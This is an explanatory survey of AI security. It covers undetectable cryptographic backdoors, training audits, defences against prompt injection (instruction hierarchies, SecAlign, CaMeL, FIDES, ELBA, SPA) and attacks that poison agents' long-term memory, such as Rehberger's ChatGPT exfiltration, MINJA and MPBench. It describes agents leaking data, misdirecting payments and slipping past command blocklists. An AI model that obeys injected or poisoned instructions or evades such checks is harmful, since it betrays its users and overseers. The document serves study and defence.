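Testing a signed model for backdoors before using it can fail in principle, as Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022. They consider a customer who has an outside company train a classifier. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) sets out the definitions. An honest trainer delivers a model *f*, while a dishonest one delivers a model *g* and keeps a secret key that lets it alter any input *x* very slightly so that *g* gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a reasonable time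 can distinguish *g* from *f*.

The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. It treats part of each input as a message *m* and another part as a possible signature *z*:

*g*(*x*) = the attacker's answer, if *z* is a valid signature on *m*

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), otherwise

In an image, *m* and *z* can occupy the lowest bits of certain pixels, where a change is invisible. Ngo and colleagues built a version of this for image classifiers. The attacker holds the private key and can sign any image. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which the security of the signature scheme prevents. Testing more images does not help, and even someone who has seen several triggered images cannot make a new one.

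This hides the backdoor only from people who query the model, because anyone who opens the file can find the part that checks signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with full access to the weights and training data, but the proof covers a narrower class of models. In these models, the trainer fills one layer with random numbers, leaves it fixed, and trains only the layer after it. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling this distribution from the honest one is as hard as certain geometric problems on lattices, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

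Both results depend on unproven assumptions of this kind, although much of modern cryptography rests on similar ones. *On Trust* (Goldwasser, 2024) calls the two guarantees "incomparable" because one covers every classifier and the other holds even against someone who inspects the model. Neither proof shows that the weights of a large language model can hide a backdoor from someone who inspects them, though Ngo and colleagues mention later work that builds cryptographic backdoors into language models. The theorem also doesn't show that real attackers use such methods. ShadowLogic and BadEngram are both easy to find by comparing the model with a clean original. When the trainer is the attacker, no clean original exists, and the theorem rules out testing as a general substitute.

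### Evidence about training

If inspecting the finished model is inconclusive, the buyer can ask for evidence of how the developer made it. In an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no official standing, Sharif proposes an unbroken chain of signed records from the training data to the model's answers. Sharif points out that Sigstore's signatures do not cover where training data came from. Signed records make a developer accountable for its claims, but a dishonest developer can sign a false record.

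Someone has to repeat the training to test the claims. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals, so that an auditor could rerun selected parts of the training and check whether each produces the next saved copy. Different GPUs round numbers differently, so the auditor had to accept small discrepancies. Other researchers soon used this tolerance to forge records.

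In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh removed the need to tolerate differences between the trainer's weights and the auditor's. In their scheme, the trainer computes at higher precision than the model needs, then rounds the results and records which way it rounded the borderline cases. An auditor who repeats the training with this record gets identical weights, even on a different type of GPU, and can check them by comparing digests. They demonstrated this on an image classifier and a small GPT-2 model. The auditor still has to repeat the training, which only a few organisations could afford for the largest models.

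A cryptographic proof that training followed the rules would spare the auditor that work, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million weights.

Each of these methods must also control the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and her co-authors pointed out that their second construction changes only those numbers, so a trainer who used it could pass an audit of every later step. The buyer can supply the numbers, or several parties can generate them together, which is sound as long as at least one party is honest. Even then, a model trained correctly on poisoned data would pass a perfect audit.

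Another reply gives up on finding the backdoor and tries to make it harmless. In 2024 Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed that this is possible for some tasks. Suppose the correct answer *f* is linear, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*), and suppose the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Instead of asking the suspect model *g* about *x*, the user picks a random *r* and computes

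*g*(*x* + *r*) − *g*(*r*)

Each of the two queries is a completely random input on its own, so any trigger the attacker put into *x* is gone. If *g* is wrong on at most 5 per cent of all inputs, at least one of the two outputs is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. The user repeats this with fifteen values of *r* and takes the most common result. The chance that most of the attempts fail is about 1 in 30,000, whatever the attacker planted.

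The method works only for tasks whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule, and the user has to know what kind of rule it is. No such rule determines whether a request is dangerous or a summary is faithful. Goldwasser herself told an audience at OpenAI in 2024 that protecting models from this type of attack was "certainly not a solved problem".

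## Fixed rules for language models: prompts and outside enforcement

A signed manifest can cover a model's standing instructions as well as its weights, so the owner can be sure that the model started with the right rules. The manifest cannot ensure that the model follows them, because untrusted text can override any rule given to the model as text.

An ordinary processor can mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. A language model instead receives everything as one sequence of tokens: the developer's rules (the system prompt), the user's request, and any web pages, emails and tool results that arrive later. Special markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model computes each new token from the whole sequence. A hostile sentence in a web page can therefore override the rules without changing them, by influencing the next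 few tokens more than the rules do. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full privileges.

### A read-only rule file

The simplest way to keep the rules fixed is to store them in a file that the assistant has no permission to change. At the start of each session, a small program outside the model computes the file's digest, compares it with a signed record, and loads the text into the system prompt. If text on a web page leads the assistant to try to add a rule, the operating system blocks the write, and the next session starts from the original text. This adds almost no overhead and limits the damage to one session, provided the assistant saved nothing elsewhere.

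Even when a rule is intact, the model may still fail to apply it during the session. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested a strict set of privacy rules that an earlier project had developed by automated search. When anyone requests information about a person, the agent (a model that can use tools) must check the sender's identity, ask the person concerned for consent, and wait for the reply. Under the attacks that project had found, agents leaked only 1.9 to 3.0 per cent of the sensitive items.

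Shim and colleagues devised three new attacks. In one, the attacker shares a document with a blank section for the agent to complete. The model treats this as ordinary teamwork instead of a request for information, so it never starts the identity check. In another, the attacker asks the agent to clean up a list of real and invented records, and sees which are real because the agent refuses to delete them. These attacks leaked between 44 and 76 per cent of the items without changing the rules or injecting instructions. The model had to judge whether the rules applied, and the attacker could influence that judgement.

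### Training models to rank instructions

One response is to train the model to give more weight to instructions from trusted sources. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's system message highest, then the user's messages, then the model's own outputs, with tool results last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For instance, a car salesman bot should speak Spanish if a user asks it to. If an instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, such as a user's order to sell a car for one dollar, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

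They generated two kinds of training example:

- For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
- For conflicting instructions, they put a hostile instruction at a low rank and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen it. A second model, rewarded for fooling the first, wrote the injections for web search results.

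This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract the system message by 63 per cent. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) by more than 30 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the model refused some harmless requests.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, identified a weakness in this kind of training, which raises the probability of the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one. Each of their training examples has three parts: an input *x* containing an injection, the answer *y*₁ to the real instruction, and the answer *y*₂ to the injected one. Earlier methods only make *y*₁ more likely, by minimising −log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*). SecAlign trains the model to prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂, so the model also learns to avoid *y*₂.

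Chen and colleagues trained a model on two simple attacks and tested it on stronger ones. Hand-written injections never succeeded. They also tried attacks that use the model's weights to search for a string, usually gibberish, that makes an injection work. Most of these succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. One such attack had succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time against an earlier trained defence.

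A third approach changes how the model represents untrusted text. A model normally converts a word into the same list of numbers wherever it appears. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates these numbers by 90 degrees for text marked as data, so a pair (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). An attacker cannot undo this by adding fake markers to a web page, because the program that feeds the model applies the rotation to the whole page. With the 90-degree rotation, Qwen3-8B scored 71.4 per cent on a test of separating instructions from data, the highest score for any of the eight angles tried. The company running the model still has to label each part of the input correctly, and the model has to learn to treat rotated text as data.

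The case for training is strong because the protection is built into the model and needs no extra software beyond correct role markers. The model can still read untrusted text and act on the useful parts, and the protection can extend to attacks that the developers did not anticipate. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the hierarchy to five ranks and compares them to Biba's rule against writing to a higher level. Unlike Biba's monitor, which refuses such writes, training only makes the model less likely to obey untrusted instructions.

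### Attackers who adapt

The early tests used fixed lists of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues instead designed attacks against each of twelve published defences and kept improving the attacks. Previously reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, including 96 per cent against a later model trained with the SecAlign method.

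Defences that only reword the prompt did no better. One sets off the trusted text with special markers, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Human testers found 265 successful attacks on the defence that uses markers and 178 on the one that repeats the request.

Newer models are harder to fool, but repeated attacks still often succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the attack success rate was 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63.0 per cent after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The lower observed rate means that the model resists some attacks consistently.

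Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many prompt injection failures as a model from four months earlier. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the most robust model and the strongest attacker. It resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66 per cent at the largest budget.

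A developer can add each new attack to the training data, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on hand-written attacks may still fail on unseen ones. Gemini's developers trained it on a much wider range of attacks and got more general protection. This training makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. Anderson's panel objected to testing by tiger teams for the same reason.

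Training models to respect ranks also makes it more dangerous to give text the wrong rank. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that ordinary training data reinforces the ranking too, because it contains many conversations in which the assistant obeys the system message. One attack, ChatInject, forges role markers inside a tool result so that the result looks more privileged. The software that assembles the prompt is therefore part of the trusted base, because if it lets such markers through or puts outside text under the wrong role, the model's training makes it more likely to obey that text.

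*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks, using an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that didn't fail was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking an answer for a known secret is easier than judging whether a payment is legitimate, but both checks can be done outside the model.

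### Two models and a fixed plan

Outside enforcement assumes that a model will obey some of the hostile text it reads, and limits what can happen as a result. Simon Willison's dual-model pattern uses a privileged model, which sees only trusted text and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program passes data between them under variable names, so the privileged model never sees the contents.

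Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email from a supplier, Brann, to be sent to her manager. The privileged model writes:

```
email   = read_latest_email(from = "Brann")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", email)
send_email(to = manager, body = summary)
```

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may follow it. But the model can only produce text, so the mailbox stays private, although the manager may get a misleading summary.

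A fixed plan can still carry an attacker's data into a sensitive place. If the user asks the assistant to pay the account named in Brann's email, and the email is forged, every step follows her request but the money goes to the attacker. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a check for this. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program before anyone opens the untrusted data.
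2. An interpreter runs the program and sends untrusted text to the quarantined model when it needs reading.
3. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with the tool's policy. A payment policy might require the account number to come from a trusted source.

Researchers test most of these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace messaging (Slack) settings, with attacks hidden in the data that tools return. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. All attacks of the kind it was designed to stop failed.

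### FIDES and its labels

A plan written in advance works poorly when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let the model choose its steps as it goes, but track the trust level of everything it has read. Their system, FIDES, labels each piece of data with its trust level, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a list of the people allowed to read it.

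When data from two sources mixes, the result is untrusted if either source is, and only people allowed to read both may read it:

(T, {Ann, Ben, Cai}) ⊔ (U, {Ben, Cai, Dee}) = (U, {Ben, Cai})

The sign ⊔ means "combined with". FIDES labels a model's output with the combination of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output. Ordinary code then applies two policies before a tool runs:

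- A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

A designer can relax the first policy for some arguments. For example, the policy for sending an email might require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the body.

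With labels alone, reading one email would block all of the agent's later consequential calls, the same problem as under Biba's low-water mark. FIDES avoids this by hiding any tool result that would lower the label of the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. The planner receives only a variable name, which it can pass to other tools or to a quarantined model. The table shows how this works under the relaxed email policy, assuming Ann may read the emails.

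| Request | What the planner reads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Send Ann my three latest emails | Variable names | Allowed |
| Send Ann a summary of them, written by the quarantined model | Variable names | Allowed, though an attacker may have distorted the summary |
| Send Ann a summary of them, written by the planner | The emails themselves | Blocked |
| If one of them asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar | A yes or no from the quarantined model | Allowed if the policy accepts yes-or-no answers from untrusted text |

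In the last case, FIDES records that the untrusted answer can only be yes or no. This endorsement rule is simple enough to certify because a reviewer can consider both possible answers. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting details, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. An attacker can still get a false meeting into the calendar, but cannot make the planner send an email instead.

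With GPT-4o as the planner, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with them on. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues found the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The next table gives the share of tasks completed without attacks.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
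| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding the data recovers some of the performance lost to the policies, except on the travel tasks. There, the policies rarely block an ordinary agent, and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41 to 68 per cent. Better models will not recover all the lost tasks, however, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

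FIDES's perfect security score depends partly on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company deploying FIDES would not have a list of the fields that attacks will use.

### Policy engines

A policy engine checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules, without tracking where the arguments came from. A rule might allow payments only to accounts on an approved list. Progent, a 2025 system of this kind, can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, which avoids rebuilding the agent. Progent's developers reported that it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

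A policy engine does not check where a call originated, so it will approve a harmful call that matches the rules. If the rules allow messages to any colleague, an attacker can make the agent send a colleague a false message. Progent also uses a language model to write the rules for each task and update them as the agent works, which gives an attacker another model to manipulate.

Rules that match the text of commands are especially fragile. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) cites a March 2026 bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The program checked only the first step of a multi-step command against its list of forbidden commands. An agent can also get around such a list by using Python to read a forbidden file, because the rules do not examine what the Python code does.

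### Agents that write typed programs

Zhou and colleagues avoid matching text by having the agent write its actions as a program in Haskell, a language whose types restrict what a program may do. Their system, ELBA, checks the types before running anything. In their example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers:

```
dblpFetchBib    : paper ID → trusted entry
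appendToBibFile : trusted entry → write to file
```

The agent can search, sort and filter freely, but only the first function can create a trusted entry, and the second accepts only trusted entries. LCF protects theorems in the same way. If the agent tries to write an invented entry, or to use Haskell's general function for writing files, the type checker rejects the program. As with LCF, the compiler and the library are part of the trusted base.

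ELBA uses an existing Haskell library to apply the low-water mark to agents that read untrusted text. A subagent reads the text and returns a sealed result, so the text doesn't contaminate the main agent. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent can still call any tools its lowered label permits.

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA with four recent models on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. All four resisted all 105 standard attacks even without the policies, so this test could not measure whether the policies helped. They then simulated the worst case by replacing a subagent's task with the attacker's text whenever the subagent read an injection. Without the policies, 16–42 per cent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, though the benchmark mistakenly flagged 29 runs that a manual review then cleared. Task completion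 fell from 67–76 per cent without the policies to 40–48 per cent with them.

This is better evidence for outside enforcement than an ordinary benchmark score, because it does not depend on the model resisting the attack. It still covers only one set of tasks and the policies written for them.

### The limits of outside enforcement

Much of the lost utility comes from tasks in which untrusted data has to determine an action. For example, a company may need to pay an outside invoice using the account number printed on it, but a strict policy blocks the payment whether the invoice is forged or genuine. Some systems ask the user to approve such actions, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that users tire of approving requests and that an attacker can try to deceive them. They consider these tasks the deepest open problem in this area.

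The guarantee also depends on correct labels and policies. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating it as untrusted by default would be safer, but would block more legitimate work until someone added the label.

Information can also leak through an agent's decisions. Suppose an agent opens one web page if a confidential email mentions a merger and a different page if it does not. The agent sends no part of the email, but whoever runs the two sites can tell from the page it opened whether the email mentions a merger. FIDES tracks direct flows of data and does not prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues explain that preventing it completely would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in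 their own system, one of which an attacker could trigger by causing an error.

None of these systems protects the user from false text. An attacker who controls the summary on the manager's screen may not need a tool call, because the attacker could trick the manager into making the payment.

### Adaptive tests of outside defences

Most results for outside defences come from fixed sets of attacks, the kind of test that made the earlier trained defences look safe. Narisetty and colleagues therefore attacked Progent with an injection written to deceive the model that updates its rules. It presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised. Progent reduced the success of standard attacks about sixfold, and this adaptive attack did no better than the standard ones. Progent's developers had also found low success rates in their own attacks on it.

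This result is encouraging but limited. Narisetty and colleagues work for a security company, and their study has not been peer reviewed. It used one small model and one hand-written attack. They think the attack may have failed partly because its milder wording was less persuasive to the agent. They did not use an automated search for stronger attacks, or try to do harm using only actions the rules allow. No comparable study had tested outside defences as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested trained ones.

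### Plans that span several requests

CaMeL and FIDES check the data an agent handles during one request, and AgentDojo erases the agent's state after each task. But many agents keep results for later. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If the invoice is forged, a hidden instruction in it may change the agent's plan on Tuesday, or the false account number may reach the payment tool even though the plan is correct.

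SPA, their system, handles each request as follows:

1. The planner reads the request, the list of tools, and descriptions of stored results, but not the results themselves.
2. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask a quarantined model, display something, branch, or repeat.
3. A checker works through the plan and computes the label of every value before any tool runs.
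4. If a tool call would break a policy, SPA rejects the whole plan and does not let the planner try again. Otherwise SPA blanks out any item that its policy forbids it to display, and an interpreter follows the plan exactly.
5. SPA stores each result with its label, which comes back with the result when a later plan retrieves it.

Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ≤ *I*(*s*)

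where *C* is the level of secrecy and *I* the level of integrity. The second condition is Biba's. SPA also applies it to decisions, by giving every step inside a branch the label of the condition that led to it. Suppose the payment tool requires trusted input:

```
invoice = retrieve(stored invoice)        -- untrusted

pay(invoice.account, invoice.total)       -- rejected: untrusted account

if invoice.total < 500:
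    pay(landlord, 900)                    -- rejected: untrusted condition
```

In the second payment, the user supplied both the landlord's account and the amount, so both are trusted. SPA still rejects it, because whoever wrote the invoice would decide whether the payment happens.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into several requests. They used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano.

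| Configuration | Tasks completed, one request | Attack success | Tasks completed, several requests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Fixed plan with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In the single-request tests, the fixed plan alone stopped all but four of 949 attacks. The label checks stopped those four but cut the share of completed tasks by almost half. Hiding the stored contents from the planner did little harm. When an earlier request had stored a suitable result, later plans retrieved it 95 per cent of the time without label checks and 90 per cent with them.

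A malicious supplier can also write a tool description that steers the planner towards its own tool. SPA can hide the descriptions from the planner by having a model invent the tools a request needs and then matching them to the installed ones. The matching failed in about three-quarters of the runs, and only 14 per cent of the single-request tasks succeeded without label checks.

These attack rates probably understate the value of the labels. AgentDojo's attacks mainly insert instructions, which don't alter a fixed plan. The labels are needed to stop a false but plausible value, such as the account number on Monday's invoice. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their test only weakly covers delayed attacks through stored data. Even when they let later planners read the stored contents without label checks, only 0.6 per cent of attacks succeeded.

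## Attacks on the long-term memory of agents

An attacker can get an agent to save a false fact or an instruction that it retrieves weeks later, in a session the attacker has no part in. The delay can also be short, as when an agent stores a forged invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday.

### How agents store and recall memory

A language model retains nothing between sessions, so an agent's long-term memory is a program that saves text and later puts it back into the model's context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides what agents save into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user and the world. Experience memory records past tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds skills, which are files of steps the agent follows when a similar task comes up.

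The simplest memory is a file of notes that the agent loads at the start of every session. Many agents also summarize a conversation when it grows too long for the context window. Larger memories often use a vector store. The program converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a request arrives, the program converts it too and fetches the few entries with the closest embeddings.

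Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle in two equations. For session *t*,

*c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)  and  *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before the session, the retrieval program ρ uses the user's request *x* to fetch some text *c* from the memory *M* that the previous session left. After the session, the update program *U* revises the memory using τ, the full record of the session, including the web pages and tool results that the agent read. If *U* copies an injection into *M*, the injection can reach any later session instead of ending with this one.

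The model then treats the text as its own knowledge, because the memory entry seldom records where the text came from and a summariser may have reworded it. Its position in the prompt can also make the model give it more weight. Hermes, an open-source agent, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. A sentence saved from a tool result, which ranks lowest in OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, therefore returns as part of the system prompt, which ranks highest.

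An attack on an agent's long-term memory works only if the agent saves the attacker's content, retrieves it for a later request, and acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures these three steps separately. If, for example, their chances of success are 90, 50 and 40 per cent, the whole attack works 18 per cent of the time. Published success rates often refer to only one of these steps.

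### ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024. Later that year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. In September he demonstrated a more serious attack on the macOS app, in which a hostile page planted a memory that made ChatGPT send the user's messages and its own replies to his server in every later conversation. Without the memory feature, the same injection would have leaked only one conversation. OpenAI blocked the route the attack used to send data out of the app, but Rehberger reported that untrusted pages could still make ChatGPT save memories.

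In February 2025, Johann Rehberger attacked the memory of Google's Gemini, which was less likely to use its tools while processing outside text. To get around this, he hid an instruction in a document that told Gemini to save a false memory once the user gave an ordinary reply such as "yes". When the user asked for a summary of the document and then replied, Gemini saved the memory as though the user had asked for it. Google judged both the likelihood and the impact of such an attack to be low.

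### AgentPoison and MINJA

Early academic work made stronger assumptions about the attacker. In AgentPoison (2024), Zhaorun Chen and colleagues placed malicious records directly in an agent's memory and searched for a trigger phrase that would make the agent retrieve them. The attacker therefore needed write access to the memory, and the trigger had to appear in the victim's request.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share one memory. Suppose the attacker wants a hospital's agent to answer questions about patient A from patient B's record:

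1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation of why the data is now under B.
2. The agent accepts this, writes out reasoning that begins by linking A to B, and looks up B. It saves the question and the reasoning as an example for future use.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The agent retrieves its earlier examples and supplies the missing link itself.
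4. After four or five cuts the explanation is gone. The memory now holds an ordinary question about A, paired with reasoning that leads to B.
5. A doctor asks about A. The agent retrieves the example, because the questions are so similar, and imitates it.

The agent writes all the harmful reasoning itself, as SEAL does when it restates a false passage.

Dong and colleagues tested six combinations of agent, model and data set, each with nine victim-target pairs. On average, 98.2 per cent of the attack queries produced the intended malicious record, and 76.8 per cent of later questions about the victim produced the attacker's reasoning. The rate for later questions ranged from 57.0 per cent for patient numbers in MIMIC-III, a hospital database, to 98.9 per cent for products in a simulated online shop. Other requests mostly worked as well as before, so users who never asked about the victim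 would have noticed little.

### Claude Code

MemoryTrap, a 2026 attack from the network company Cisco, compromised the memory of the programming agent Claude Code. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, the Cisco researcher Idan Habler explains that the attacker's influence reached both the persistent memory and other instructions that the agent trusted. One poisoned entry could then spread to later sessions, other users, and subagents (helpers that do part of an agent's job). The flaw has since been fixed. Habler gives no success rates, so the case shows that the attack was possible in a widely used product but not how reliable it was.

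How far an attack spreads between users depends on what they share. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), private memory on one machine limits the scale of an attack, whereas an attack on a shared store or summariser can affect many agents at once.

### MPBench

Dash and colleagues, most of them at Huawei Canada, built MPBench to compare attacks on the same agents. They first identified four channels through which agents write to memory.

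| Write channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The text itself |
| Standing policy | Any material the agent reads | The model's judgement of what its system prompt wants it to save |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model |
| Experience to procedure | A finished task that looks reusable | The model's judgement of what belongs in a skill |

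Nine structural weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a piece of text came from. Two are in the prompts. The policy on what to save is vague, for instance "important information", and the summarising prompt does not ask the model to treat outside text differently. The other five are in the surrounding system:

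- Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to save it and the write.
- Text from all sources shares one context window.
- An attacker can trigger compaction by supplying text of the right length.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it.
- An agent that refines its own skills takes every run without an error as confirmation, so it builds later versions around a harmful step.

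The benchmark has 3,240 attack cases in six classes. An *explicit command* tells the agent to save something. A *conditional command* takes effect when the user gives a common reply, as in Rehberger's attack on Gemini. *Repetition* states one claim several times in different words so that the summariser treats it as important. A *plausible fact* looks worth saving and contains no instruction. A *false precedent* is written to look like the agent's record of a successful past task. *Skill insertion* sets up a task with a harmful step, which the agent will include when it turns the task into a skill.

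Dash and colleagues ran these attacks on Hermes and on OpenClaw, another open-source agent. After each attack, a second language model judged whether the memory contained the attacker's instruction. If it did, the agent received a related request in a new session, and the judge checked whether the response followed the instruction. The "Both" columns below show the share of all attempts in which the agent stored the instruction and later followed it, calculated by multiplying the two rates.

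| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | Followed, if saved | Both | Hermes: saved | Followed, if saved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repetition | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
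| Skill insertion | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, so the large gap comes from their design. Hermes saves more freely, compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters, and loads what it has saved into every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the settings that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison.

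OpenClaw saved conditional commands, which wait for the user's reply, nearly four times as often as plain ones. Attacks that used plausible facts succeeded least often on OpenClaw, but they are harder to detect. The best of four prompt-injection detectors caught 84 per cent of the attacks in the first three classes but only 43 per cent of those in the last three, which contain no suspicious wording.

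These figures may not carry over to other models, since Dash and colleagues tested only one. For email, Slack and web tasks, they put the hostile text in a labelled block next to the request and told the agent not to trust it, which may have made those attacks harder. But the follow-up request always concerned the subject of the poisoned entry, which a real user might not raise for months, or at all.

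### Ordinary emails and delayed effects

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) consider the attackers in AgentPoison and MINJA unrealistic because those attackers need access to the memory or to the agent. Their attacker can only send email. The target is an office assistant that reads every incoming message and saves what it learns. In one message, the attacker claims that a colleague has a new email address. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the assistant sends the email to the attacker.

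Like the forged letter about Brann's bank account, the message contradicts nothing the assistant believes. The attacker can also improve the odds of retrieval without seeing the memory. Torres and colleagues collect typical requests *q* from a public archive of office email and score a candidate message *p* by its average similarity to them:

score(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ cos(*E*(*p*), *E*(*q*ᵢ))

where *E* gives the embedding of a text and the cosine is near 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Across five agents and four models, the agents saved about 98 per cent of the poisoned messages, and about 60 per cent of the attacks took effect on a later request.

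Some agents filter and reword text before they save it, which can destroy an attacker's carefully chosen phrase. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that avoids this by disguising the phrase as a name, because models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite a passage.

Other attacks stay hidden until a particular subject comes up. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside documents caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store invented facts about the user, and these facts influenced later sessions when they became relevant. *DriftGuard* (2026) lists several related attacks, including MemCollusion, which plants fragments that do damage only when the agent retrieves them together. Checking each entry as the agent saves it would therefore miss the attack.

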